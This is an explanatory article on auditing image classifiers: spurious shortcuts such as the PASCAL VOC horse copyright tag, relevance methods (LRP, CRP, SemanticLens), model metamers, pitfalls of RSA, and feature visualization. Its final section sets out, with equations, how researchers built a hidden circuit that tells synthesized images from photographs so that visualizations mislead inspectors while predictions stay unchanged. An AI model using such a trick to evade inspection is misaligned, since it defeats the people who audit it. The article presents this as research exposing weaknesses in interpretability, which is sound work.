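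People also don't mistake a face for a name just because the same neuron responds to both. A person can read "iPod" on an apple and still call it an apple. OpenAI considers the Stroop effect the most similar human effect. In it, people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. When OpenAI gave CLIP a similar test, it made errors on most of these words, and it can't take longer over a difficult picture as people do.

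## Horses recognized by a copyright tag, and an audit of a skin-lesion classifier

Text in a picture can help a classifier find the right label if it appears in many training pictures of one class. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag from the same online archive. One classifier learned to recognize horses largely by this tag.

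The tag is a spurious feature because it has nothing to do with what "horse" means. A classifier that depends on it can do well on test pictures from the same collection but fail on pictures from elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

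### Removing the tag, and pasting it onto a car

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the collection's 20 classes. One was a deep convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other, which relied on the tag, was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. This technique describes small patches of a greyscale picture by the directions of their edges, then summarizes how the patches differ from 256 typical patterns. It makes a separate summary for each of eight areas, such as the whole picture and each quarter, and the linear classifier weights the results.

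The researchers measured average precision, which is highest when a classifier ranks every picture of a class above all the others. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%. Across all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99% and the deep network 72.12%. The two classifiers' scores differed most for birds, dogs and sheep. The scores for horses and boats looked unremarkable, although the Fisher vector classifier recognized many of those pictures by things other than the animal or the boat.

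For pictures of horses, the deep network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where the copyright tag was. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

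Removing the tag showed that the rest of the horse picture didn't provide enough evidence for "horse", and adding it to the car showed that the tag could produce the label without a horse. But these edits only tested individual pictures, and the tag can't explain how the classifier recognized the other four fifths of the horses. Many of those pictures came from show-jumping events, and the classifier used the hurdles. It also recognized boats by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

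Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the classifiers differ. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for each area of the picture, so a tag that always appears near the same corner is easy to learn. The deep network had learned from a much larger and more varied collection, which included zebras and sorrel horses, before it was trained on the tagged pictures. Training the same network on PASCAL VOC alone would test how much the earlier training kept it from relying on the tag.

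### Sorting heatmaps into groups

The researchers first noticed the tag by looking through individual heatmaps, which is slow. They then developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a class's heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect a few from each. It shrinks every heatmap to a small grid and links each one to its most similar neighbours. From these links it builds the matrix

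L = D − W,

where W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists the number of links each heatmap has along its diagonal.

The eigenvalues of the matrix L indicate how many groups there are. Suppose heatmaps A and B are linked, C and D are linked, and there are no other links. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

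The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four groups: horse and rider, hurdles, the copyright tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The same analysis of the photographs themselves, or of the deep network's heatmaps, suggested only one group. The tag is a tiny part of each photograph, so it has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the heatmaps of a classifier that relied on it.

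SpRAy also revealed that the deep network, which ignored the tag, had learned a different spurious feature. The researchers had missed it when they inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square inputs, so they had extended the edges of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how they filled in the borders strongly affected the network's output.

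Grouping heatmaps works best when a spurious feature always appears in the same place. The tag formed two groups, probably because its position on the grid depends on the shape of the photograph. If its position had been random, it might have formed no group.

### Tracing one channel's share of a logit

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) makes a separate heatmap for each internal feature, so it can distinguish features that respond to the same pixels. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues built CRP on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that produced the horse heatmaps.

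LRP starts with a class's logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If input i has activation aᵢ and is connected to neuron j by weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The neuron passes its relevance Rⱼ down in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The relevance of an input that feeds several neurons is the sum of what it receives from each. Each neuron's shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the logit, which is called the conservation property.

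CRP adds a condition to the relevance calculation. At a chosen layer, the analyst sets the relevance of every channel except the one being studied to zero, then continues the calculation as before. A channel is one unit of a convolutional layer, taken across all its positions. The resulting heatmap shows where in the picture that channel's contribution came from.

Suppose the logit for "horse" is 4, and two channels contribute 3 and 1 to it. The first responds to manes and gets all its input from the horse's head. The second responds to thin white strokes and gets a quarter of its input from the bridle on the head and three quarters from a tag in the corner.

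| Heatmap | Head | Corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mane channel only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stroke channel only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ordinary LRP | 3.25 | 0.75 | 4 |

The stroke channel's heatmap distributes only that channel's 1 point. It also shows that the channel responded to something on the horse's head, which the ordinary heatmap combines with the mane.

A rule can conserve the total and still divide it wrongly, for example by giving all 4 points to one arbitrary pixel. The proportional rule also needs adjusting when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, the rule assigns them relevances of 50 and −49, which add up to 1 but are not very informative about the picture. Researchers use variants of the rule that avoid such extreme values.

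LRP avoids one error of gradients. In the earlier example where the cat logit stopped rising once fur reached 2, the gradient gave fur no credit, but LRP would give it all 8 points, the same as ablation. However, LRP can also give high relevance to a feature that isn't necessary for the label. Suppose the later layer responds to the sum of fur and whiskers, again up to a ceiling of 2, and both have an activation of 2. LRP gives them 4 points each, yet removing either one leaves the logit at 8.

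### Similar activations with opposite effects

Relevance can also distinguish channels that look like duplicates. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, that responded to buttons and keys. Their activations were similar on a picture of a remote control and on one of a laptop, but the network used them as evidence for different labels. Channels that responded to round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a channel that responded to keyboard layouts had the reverse.

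The same reasoning applies to the example pictures that researchers use to name a feature. Achtibat and colleagues propose choosing the pictures where a feature has the highest relevance, instead of those that activate it most. The two sets can differ because a feature may respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the label. For one group of channels, the pictures with the highest activations suggested that the channels responded to white strokes in general, but those with the highest relevance showed that the network mainly used the channels to detect written characters.

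### A watermark on safes, mops and whistles

Achtibat and colleagues found those channels in an experiment on a watermark. A VGG-16's heatmap for an ImageNet picture of a safe was brightest along a horizontal band where a watermark crossed the picture. To find the channels responsible, they added up each channel's relevance within the band. They then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes.

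The ablation confirmed that these channels helped the network recognize the safe, but the network had enough other evidence to label it correctly without them. The watermark was therefore a spurious feature with a limited effect on this picture, unlike the tag on the horse picture. Setting a channel to zero also removes its response to the safe itself, such as fine lines on the dial, so some of the lost confidence may have nothing to do with the watermark. Painting out the watermark and leaving the channels alone would show how much of the loss was due to the watermark.

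Next, the researchers looked for other classes that used the same channels. Channel 361 was relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and pictures in these classes carried similar watermarks. Pictures of a mop and a safe can thus share a feature because both have a watermark, and the feature counts towards the correct label each time. The same channel also helped the network recognize pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads.

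Channel 361 is therefore spurious for "safe" but valid for "puma". Whether a feature is spurious depends on the label and on what activated the feature, so inspecting the channel alone isn't enough to tell. Deleting the channel to stop the network from using watermarks could also make the network worse at recognizing pumas. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the channel's effect separately for each class.

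### Whether people notice the faulty classifier

People still have to interpret such an explanation correctly. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned pictures, online workers who judged saliency maps did little better than guessing. In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar study that included CRP. They trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They recruited 25 online workers for each of five kinds of explanation and asked them whether the border had affected the classifier's prediction.

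The table shows how often the workers were right with three of the methods. Grad-CAM is a kind of class activation map, and integrated gradients is a refined version of the pixel gradient.

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Workers who saw integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, yet reported the highest confidence, at about 77%. Those who saw CRP were about as confident and right far more often, although they rated the explanations as the least clear. The CRP group also saw example pictures for each feature, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the heatmaps. Adding a group that saw ordinary LRP heatmaps with the same kind of examples would have separated the two effects.

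The workers also knew which fault to look for, which made their task easier than that of the people who examined PASCAL VOC before anyone had noticed the copyright tag. Even so, the CRP group blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. If 10 out of 100 classifiers relied on the border and the same error rates applied, people would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 25 of the other 90, so nearly three quarters of their warnings would be false.

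### Searching a network's neurons by meaning

CRP shows which neurons mattered for one picture, but a person still has to work out what each neuron responds to. SemanticLens automates this step with a second network, such as CLIP, that represents pictures and text in the same space (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*).

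For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, typically 30, and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant parts. CLIP turns each cropped picture into a vector, and the average of these vectors becomes the neuron's position in the space. An analyst can then search for neurons by typing a word. SemanticLens ranks each neuron by

score = cos(word, neuron) − cos(baseline, neuron),

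where cos is the cosine similarity and the baseline is the vector of an empty text prompt. Subtracting the baseline removes the similarity that a neuron would have with any text.

An average can misrepresent a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Suppose half of a neuron's pictures have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each kind but 1 to any concept exactly between them, so the search could return a concept that appears in none of the pictures. To detect such neurons, Dreyer and colleagues split the pictures into two clusters and compute 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clusters. The result is 1 in this example and would be 0 if the two clusters had the same meaning.

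SemanticLens can also compare networks. One ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a mop-like feature that it used for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog with a white corded coat. A version trained more extensively had a separate feature for the dog. Features with similar meanings don't necessarily play similar roles. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are close in CLIP's space but could function very differently in a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart.

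### Checking the features for "ox"

To audit a class, the analyst writes one list of things the classifier should use and another of things it shouldn't. SemanticLens scores each neuron by its best match on each list. It then combines these scores with the neuron's relevance to the class, because a neuron that responds to palm trees is harmless if the classifier doesn't use it to predict "ox".

Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on the more extensively trained ResNet-50. For "ox", the list of valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some of the neurons relevant for "ox" matched these concepts, but others matched carts, palm trees and people from India, which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. The neuron for Indian people was also relevant for "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the one for palm trees was also relevant for "swim trunks". A watermark neuron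 relevant for "ox" also contributed to "bulletproof vest" and "safe".

The researchers then tested whether these features could produce the label "ox" without an ox in the picture. They used an image generator to make pictures of only the spurious features and compared their ox logits with those of real ox pictures. The real picture had the higher logit in more than 98% of pairs when the generated picture contained only one of the features, and in 91% when it showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees. For more than half of the generated pictures of this scene, "ox" was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes.

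No single feature behaved like the horse tag, but three together came much closer, so an audit that tested each feature separately would have found little cause for concern. The test also depends on the image generator, which could have added something ox-like to a scene with a cart, so a person should check the pictures.

Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 other ImageNet classes and found that the classifier used spurious or background features for all of them. It used snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and people with dark skin for "steel drum". The number of affected classes depends on which features the analyst counts as spurious, since a shovel in snow may well be a snow shovel. Using a feature for dark skin to recognize a drum is harder to defend, and Dreyer and colleagues mention it as a possible sign of unfairness.

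### Comparing a melanoma classifier with a dermatologist's checklist

Medicine has a more principled way to list valid features. Dermatologists check a mole for the five ABCDE signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* lists them as asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter over 6 mm, and evolution (change over time).

Dreyer and colleagues applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 trained on images from the public ISIC 2019 collection to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. They compared its neurons with the ABCDE signs of melanoma and used the results to find and correct faults in the classifier. The foundation models they used included WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions, which is better suited to these medical terms than a model trained mostly on everyday photographs.

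Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.31 to "irregular border", 0.22 to "ruler" and 0.25 to the empty prompt. Subtracting the empty-prompt similarity gives scores of 0.06 for the valid concept and −0.03 for the spurious one, so the neuron counts as a border detector. A neuron with scores of −0.02 and 0.07 would count as a ruler detector, which would be a concern if it had high relevance for "melanoma". If both scores were negative, the neuron would match neither list, and someone would have to look at its pictures.

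The classifier can only partly match the checklist. It can't directly assess evolution from a single photograph, which doesn't show how a mole has changed. It can judge diameter only if it has some indication of scale. A ruler in the picture could provide this, but it could also be a spurious feature if doctors measured suspicious moles more often than harmless ones. A ruler neuron would activate equally in both cases. To tell them apart, one could keep the ruler in the picture and change the size of the mole. If the melanoma logit rose only for large moles, the classifier would be using the ruler for scale.

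Suspicious neurons can also help developers find problems in the training data. SemanticLens stores the pictures that activate each neuron most, so a developer who found a ruler neuron could look up the pictures with rulers and check whether they were mostly melanomas. The developer could then balance the collection or paint out the rulers and retrain the classifier. Deleting the neuron would be quicker, but it might also remove something useful, as with the channel for watermarks and whiskers.

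### Three premises behind trusting an audited classifier

An audit is a reason to trust a classifier only if the features it found are the ones the classifier uses, it didn't miss any important ones, and those features still predict the label wherever people deploy the classifier.

The strongest evidence that a classifier uses a feature comes from changing the feature and seeing the label change. The horse tag has this kind of evidence, at least for the pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited. An audit based on similarity and relevance scores gives weaker evidence, because it depends on CLIP describing the neurons correctly and LRP dividing the logit correctly. One could test a melanoma classifier by editing one sign at a time. *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a related test, in which the models had to tell harmless moles from melanomas when one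 sign, such as border irregularity, was the same in both pictures.

Some features will also look important by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this for networks that predict the activity of DNA, with a method that also accepts CRP scores. If an analyst tested 512 unrelated neurons at the usual 5% level, about 26 would pass. The method therefore tests a whole layer first, then smaller and smaller groups of similar neurons, and stops wherever a group fails. A group of size C in a layer of M neurons must reach

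p ≤ 0.05 × C/M,

where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the group carried no information beyond the rest of the layer. For one neuron out of 512, the limit is about 0.0001. This protects against chance findings, but not against spurious features. The copyright tag would pass easily, because it really did predict "horse" in that collection.

Showing that an audit missed nothing is harder. The copyright tag went unnoticed for almost a decade in a widely used image collection, and the people who found it then missed the blue strips in their own network. Methods such as TCAV test only the concepts an analyst thinks of. SemanticLens improves on them by also listing the relevant neurons that match none of those concepts, which is how Dreyer and colleagues discovered the palm trees and the watermark.

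However, a neuron that matches a valid concept can also respond to something else. If it responds at full strength to irregular borders and at half strength to hair, its top 30 pictures might all show irregular borders, and the audit would count it as valid. Nanda's objection about incomplete explanations applies here too. This problem may matter more for the melanoma classifier than for the ResNet-50, because the melanoma classifier is a VGG-16, and Dreyer and colleagues found several polysemantic neurons in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

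Inspecting the network cannot show whether the features will still predict the label, because that depends on the pictures the classifier will receive. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to miss horses in photographs from outside the collection. The test score can hide how many more it would miss. Suppose a fifth of the horse pictures in a test set have the tag, two fifths show hurdles and two fifths show neither. A classifier that finds all the horses in the first group, 90% in the second and 60% in the third finds 80% overall, but it would find only 60% in pictures from a farm with no tags or hurdles.

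Valid features can fail too. *Federated and Transfer Learning Methods for the Classification of Melanoma* warns that the ISIC pictures come mostly from fair-skinned people, and that classifiers tested on such pictures are more likely to misdiagnose people with darker skin. A neuron that detects colour variation on pale skin could pass the audit because colour variation is one of the ABCDE signs, yet respond poorly to it on dark skin. Equipment can also influence a classifier. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the spurious features that medical classifiers have used.

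A hospital would therefore need to test the classifier on its own patients, with separate results for different skin tones and cameras. An audit of the features could help the hospital choose what to test. For example, if the classifier relied on a neuron for colour variation, the hospital could collect images of melanomas with varied colour on light and dark skin and compare how strongly the neuron responds.

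## Unrecognizable images that a network treats as the same object

A neuron that responds to colour variation in photographs of moles may also respond to patterns that no dermatologist would call colour variation. Analysts usually test neurons on pictures of recognizable things, so they rarely see such patterns. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find images that give a network almost the same activations as a photograph. Many of these images looked like noise to people, but the network gave them the same label as the photograph.

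In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same shade of yellow. Feather and colleagues call their images model metamers. Each one reveals an invariance, a difference between inputs that doesn't change a system's response. People have invariances too, since we recognize a chair from many angles. A model metamer can show whether a network has invariances that people lack.

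### From noise to a matching image

The search starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

error = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of all activations in a chosen layer for the photograph and A′ is the same list for the new image. If A were (3, 4) and A′ were (3, 3.9), the error would be 0.1/5 = 0.02. The search takes 24,000 steps, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout. Feature visualization also adjusts pixels, but to make one feature strongly active, whereas a metamer has to reproduce a whole layer.

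In these networks, if the photograph and the metamer produce matching activations at one layer, they also match at every later layer, because later layers receive no other information about the image. Activations at earlier layers can still differ.

The search never produces a perfect match, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for using an image. The image's activations had to match the photograph's better than chance on three measures, with chance based on a million random pairs of training pictures. The network also had to assign both images to the same category, out of 16.

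Metamers can arise because many networks shrink their maps by keeping only some of the values. For example, if a network keeps only the first and third pixels in a row of four, a striped row (1, 0, 1, 0) and a plain white row (1, 1, 1, 1) both become (1, 1). Every later layer then computes the same values for both rows, though a person might easily see the stripes. The skipped pixels could hold any values, including noise, without changing the result.

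### How often people recognized the object

Feather and colleagues first tested ten image classifiers, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. They made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. Online participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 category icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had identified about 89% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did about as well or better.

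For most networks, metamers from the early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people could fully recognize them. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers and was close to guessing for those from the last layers. People's wrong answers for the late layers showed no reliable pattern, so these images apparently didn't remind them of some other object either.

The task was lenient because participants only had to name the category. Feather and colleagues didn't ask whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, since a person would notice differences between two bears that a classifier may reasonably ignore.

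People also did poorly at recognizing late-layer metamers from four networks trained without labels. These networks had learned to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape made no difference. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave similar results, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

### Changes that made metamers easier to recognize

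Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give the correct label despite adversarial changes to the pixels, was the most consistent way to make metamers easier for people to recognize. People recognized metamers from these networks significantly more often, whereas training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit. Even so, late-layer metamers from every network that Feather and colleagues tested remained harder to recognize than photographs.

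Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't fully explain the improvement. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant. One smoothed its maps before shrinking them, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The version with smoothing had much more recognizable metamers. In the four-pixel example, averaging neighbouring pairs would give (0.5, 0.5) for the stripes and (1, 1) for the white row, so the network could still distinguish them. Smoothing mainly improved metamers from the middle layers and did little for those from the last layer.

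When Feather and colleagues showed late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, those networks also generally gave the wrong label. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from invariances specific to one network rather than invariances that all networks share.

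If so, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognize. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching between networks every ten steps of the search. Late-layer metamers made with four convolutional networks were recognizable, while those made with four ordinary vision transformers were not. Other networks recognized about 42% of the late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments.

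Lukas and colleagues judged the results using other networks, image-quality measures and their own inspection, but did not run a controlled experiment on people. The correlation Feather and colleagues found makes other networks a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human judges. For example, vision transformers with adversarial training produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often mislabelled.

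### What agreement on photographs leaves open

A network and a person can agree about every photograph while relying on different things. Suppose a made-up feature computes

activation = outline + fine texture,

and a person recognizes cats by the outline alone. In every photograph of a cat, the outline has strength 3 and the texture has strength 1, so the activation is 4. Pictures without a cat have neither. An analyst who tested the feature on photographs would find that it followed the outline perfectly. But an image with no outline and a texture of 4 also gives an activation of 4, and a search that starts from noise could easily find it.

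The same doubt applies to neuron 4e:55. A metamer of a cat's face, matched at that neuron's layer, would activate the neuron about as strongly as the face does. If people saw no V in the metamer, "V detector" would still usefully describe the neuron's response to photographs, but not its response to the metamer.

Metamers reveal only some of these cases, because they have to match every activation in a layer, and two images can share one feature without matching on the rest. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) keeps one response steady while pushing the rest of the representation as far from the original as possible. It reports that, at every layer, the resulting images were farther from the original photograph than a baseline of natural images, while metamers were much closer.

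Cameras don't produce images like these, and unrecognizable metamers are not a good reason to expect a classifier to fail in ordinary use. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that networks often match people's judgments on natural pictures and sounds. They also point out that many different networks can fit the same training data, so it is unsurprising that they respond differently to unnatural inputs. Across 26 image networks, those with more recognizable metamers were not more accurate on line drawings, distorted photographs and other unusual pictures.

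The reply is much weaker as a defence of the claim that the network and the person use the same features. Testing that claim requires separating features that normally occur together, which often produces an unnatural image. A sports car with a copyright tag pasted onto it was also an unnatural picture, but it showed that a classifier could label a picture "horse" because of a spurious feature. Metamers are less specific than that edit, because they can show that the network accepts something people can't recognize without showing which part of the noise activated which feature.

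To make the images look more natural, Feather and colleagues added a penalty for rough, noisy pixels to the search. People then recognized more of a standard AlexNet's metamers, though still far fewer than ordinary photographs. Some of this improvement may have come from the penalty itself, which adds an assumption about natural images that the network may lack. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes a different added term that makes any network appear to share very few invariances with people, and therefore recommends comparing networks without such terms.

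A harder objection is that each person may also have invariances that nobody else shares. Researchers can't check this by making metamers for a human brain, because the search needs access to all the activations and weights. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and smoothing reduced the invariances specific to one network, so a recognition system doesn't need so many. Their reply makes the objection less likely to explain the whole result, but people may still have some of these invariances.

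### Similar arrangements from different features

The first five image networks that Feather and colleagues tested included the two that then ranked highest on a benchmark for predicting activity in monkeys' visual areas. Across 26 networks, benchmark scores had no statistically significant relationship with how well people recognized the networks' metamers. A network can therefore resemble the brain by this measure and still have invariances that people lack.

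Another common way to compare a network with a brain is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers show both systems the same pictures and measure, within each system, how different the activations are for each pair. They then correlate the two lists of differences. A high RSA score means that pairs with very different activations in one system tend to have very different activations in the other. The method is convenient for comparing very different systems because researchers don't need to match individual neurons.

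However, the score doesn't show which features separated the pictures. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) imagine one system that responds only to how surfaces reflect light and another that responds only to shape. Both would place a glossy balloon near a light bulb and far from a dog.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can mislead. On scales from 0 to 10, the balloon scores 9 for gloss and 10 for roundness, the light bulb scores 8 for both, and the dog scores 1 for gloss and 2 for roundness. A second set of pictures keeps the light bulb but replaces the others with a matte balloon (gloss 1, roundness 10) and a glossy dog figurine (gloss 9, roundness 2).

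| Pair of pictures | Difference in gloss | Difference in roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy balloon and light bulb | 1 | 2 |
| Glossy balloon and dog | 8 | 8 |
| Light bulb and dog | 7 | 6 |
| Matte balloon and light bulb | 7 | 2 |
| Matte balloon and glossy figurine | 8 | 8 |
| Light bulb and glossy figurine | 1 | 6 |

The correlation between the two systems is 0.98 for the first three pairs and −0.06 for the last three. Neither system has changed, but gloss and roundness no longer go together.

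Dujmović and colleagues produced the same effect in real networks. They trained one VGG-16 on ordinary small photographs from ten classes, and others on copies in which the position of a single coloured pixel indicated the class. The pixel-trained networks labelled pictures perfectly with the pixel and were near chance without it, so they had evidently learned little else. In one version, classes that were far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels that were far apart. When the test pictures contained the pixels, that version's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for networks trained with pixel positions unrelated to the ordinary network's distances between classes.

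One network relied on a small patch added to each picture. It matched recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and on the same pictures without the patch did.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the positions to imitate a known arrangement, and such a match seems unlikely to happen by accident. An earlier version of the paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), reports a less contrived test in which the researchers placed the pixels according to ordinary categories, with those for living things close together and those for objects farther away. The resulting network matched human brain scans about as well as one trained on unaltered photographs. Many features could vary with such categories, since dogs and cats resemble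 each other in colour and texture as well as shape.

If a representation is only how a system arranges things relative to one another, a high score on representational similarity analysis (RSA) shows similar representations by definition. But a researcher who wants to know whether a network recognizes dogs by their shape or by a pixel needs other evidence.

### When RSA scores are too low

Dujmović and colleagues still considered RSA useful for rejecting models, because a correct model of the brain should arrange pictures as the brain does. However, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs can allow many equally useful representations with different arrangements. They also found this in networks trained on images, and report that an arrangement can drift during training. A low RSA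 score might therefore reflect a difference between two equally good solutions.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. RSA scores reliably showed whether two networks computed the same function only when extra constraints forced each network into a unique arrangement. Without them, scores varied unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. The mathematics is exact for these networks, but they are much simpler than image classifiers.

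Features that are easy to compute can also dominate the score. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks' activations can vary much more with easy features than with hard ones, even when both matter equally for the output. If an easy feature moves the activations by 10 and a hard one moves them by 1 in a perpendicular direction, the total distance is √101, or about 10.05, so the hard feature barely affects it. In some cases, networks trained only on hard features looked more like networks that computed easy features than like others trained on the same task.

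More data doesn't necessarily identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used networks to simulate people's judgments of which pictures are similar. Even with millions of these judgments, a standard comparison identified the network that had produced them less than 80% of the time. When the judgments come from real people, it's possible that none of the candidate networks is right, so the best match could be even more misleading.

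Choosing better images may help more than collecting more of them. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) recommend changing images in ways that test a specific theory, as the matte balloon and the glossy figurine do. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a broader argument by Bowers and colleagues that many celebrated similarities between networks and people were never tested in a way that could have shown them to be false. Metamers provide one such test, but passing it isn't enough. A network that only copied its input would pass, because its metamers would look the same as the original photographs, but it wouldn't recognize anything.

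## Feature visualizations that were made to mislead

Researchers often name a feature after looking at a feature visualization, an image synthesized to activate the feature strongly. If the image contains both whiskers and shiny car fronts, as it did for neuron 4e:55, they may conclude that cats and cars share the neuron. This assumes that whatever activates a feature in the visualization also activates it in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that this assumption can fail completely. They altered networks so that the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa, or a different class's pattern, while the networks labelled photographs almost exactly as before.

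### Gradient ascent on an image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out the standard method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). A program starts with an image x of random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x,

where a is the feature's activation and η is a small step size. The method is called gradient ascent because each step follows ∂a/∂x, the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.

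Without constraints, the search often produces fine-grained noise that activates the feature strongly but forms no recognizable image. Researchers therefore filter out fine grain, or shift and rotate the image at random during the search, which favours patterns that still activate the feature after small movements. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a newer constraint, MaCo, which treats the image as a sum of waves. MaCo fixes each wave's strength at its average across a collection of photographs, so the search can change only where the waves' peaks fall.

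The constraints that make feature visualizations easier to read also limit what they can show. Suppose a feature's activation is stripes + 5 × grain. An unconstrained search for an image that maximizes the activation would mostly add grain. A search that filters out grain would produce a clear picture of stripes, although the feature is five times as sensitive to grain.

### A feather detector that visualizes as a donut

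Geirhos and colleagues started with the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class. They wanted a unit, A, that would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a donut when someone visualized it. They built it from the network's feather unit F, its donut unit D, and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. In simplified form, the circuit computes

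B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C,

where k is a large constant, say 100. On a photograph of a feather, with F at 8, D at 1 and E at 1, B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, the same as the original feather unit. On random noise, with F at 1, D at 2 and E at 0, C is 0 and A is 2, the same as the donut unit. As long as E stays at 0, the search can raise A only by raising D, so it draws a donut.

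Classifier E's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of unseen images correctly. The researchers copied the circuit to every unit in the last layer and gave each one the visualization of another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. To produce the Mona Lisa, they replaced D with a filter that matched the painting.

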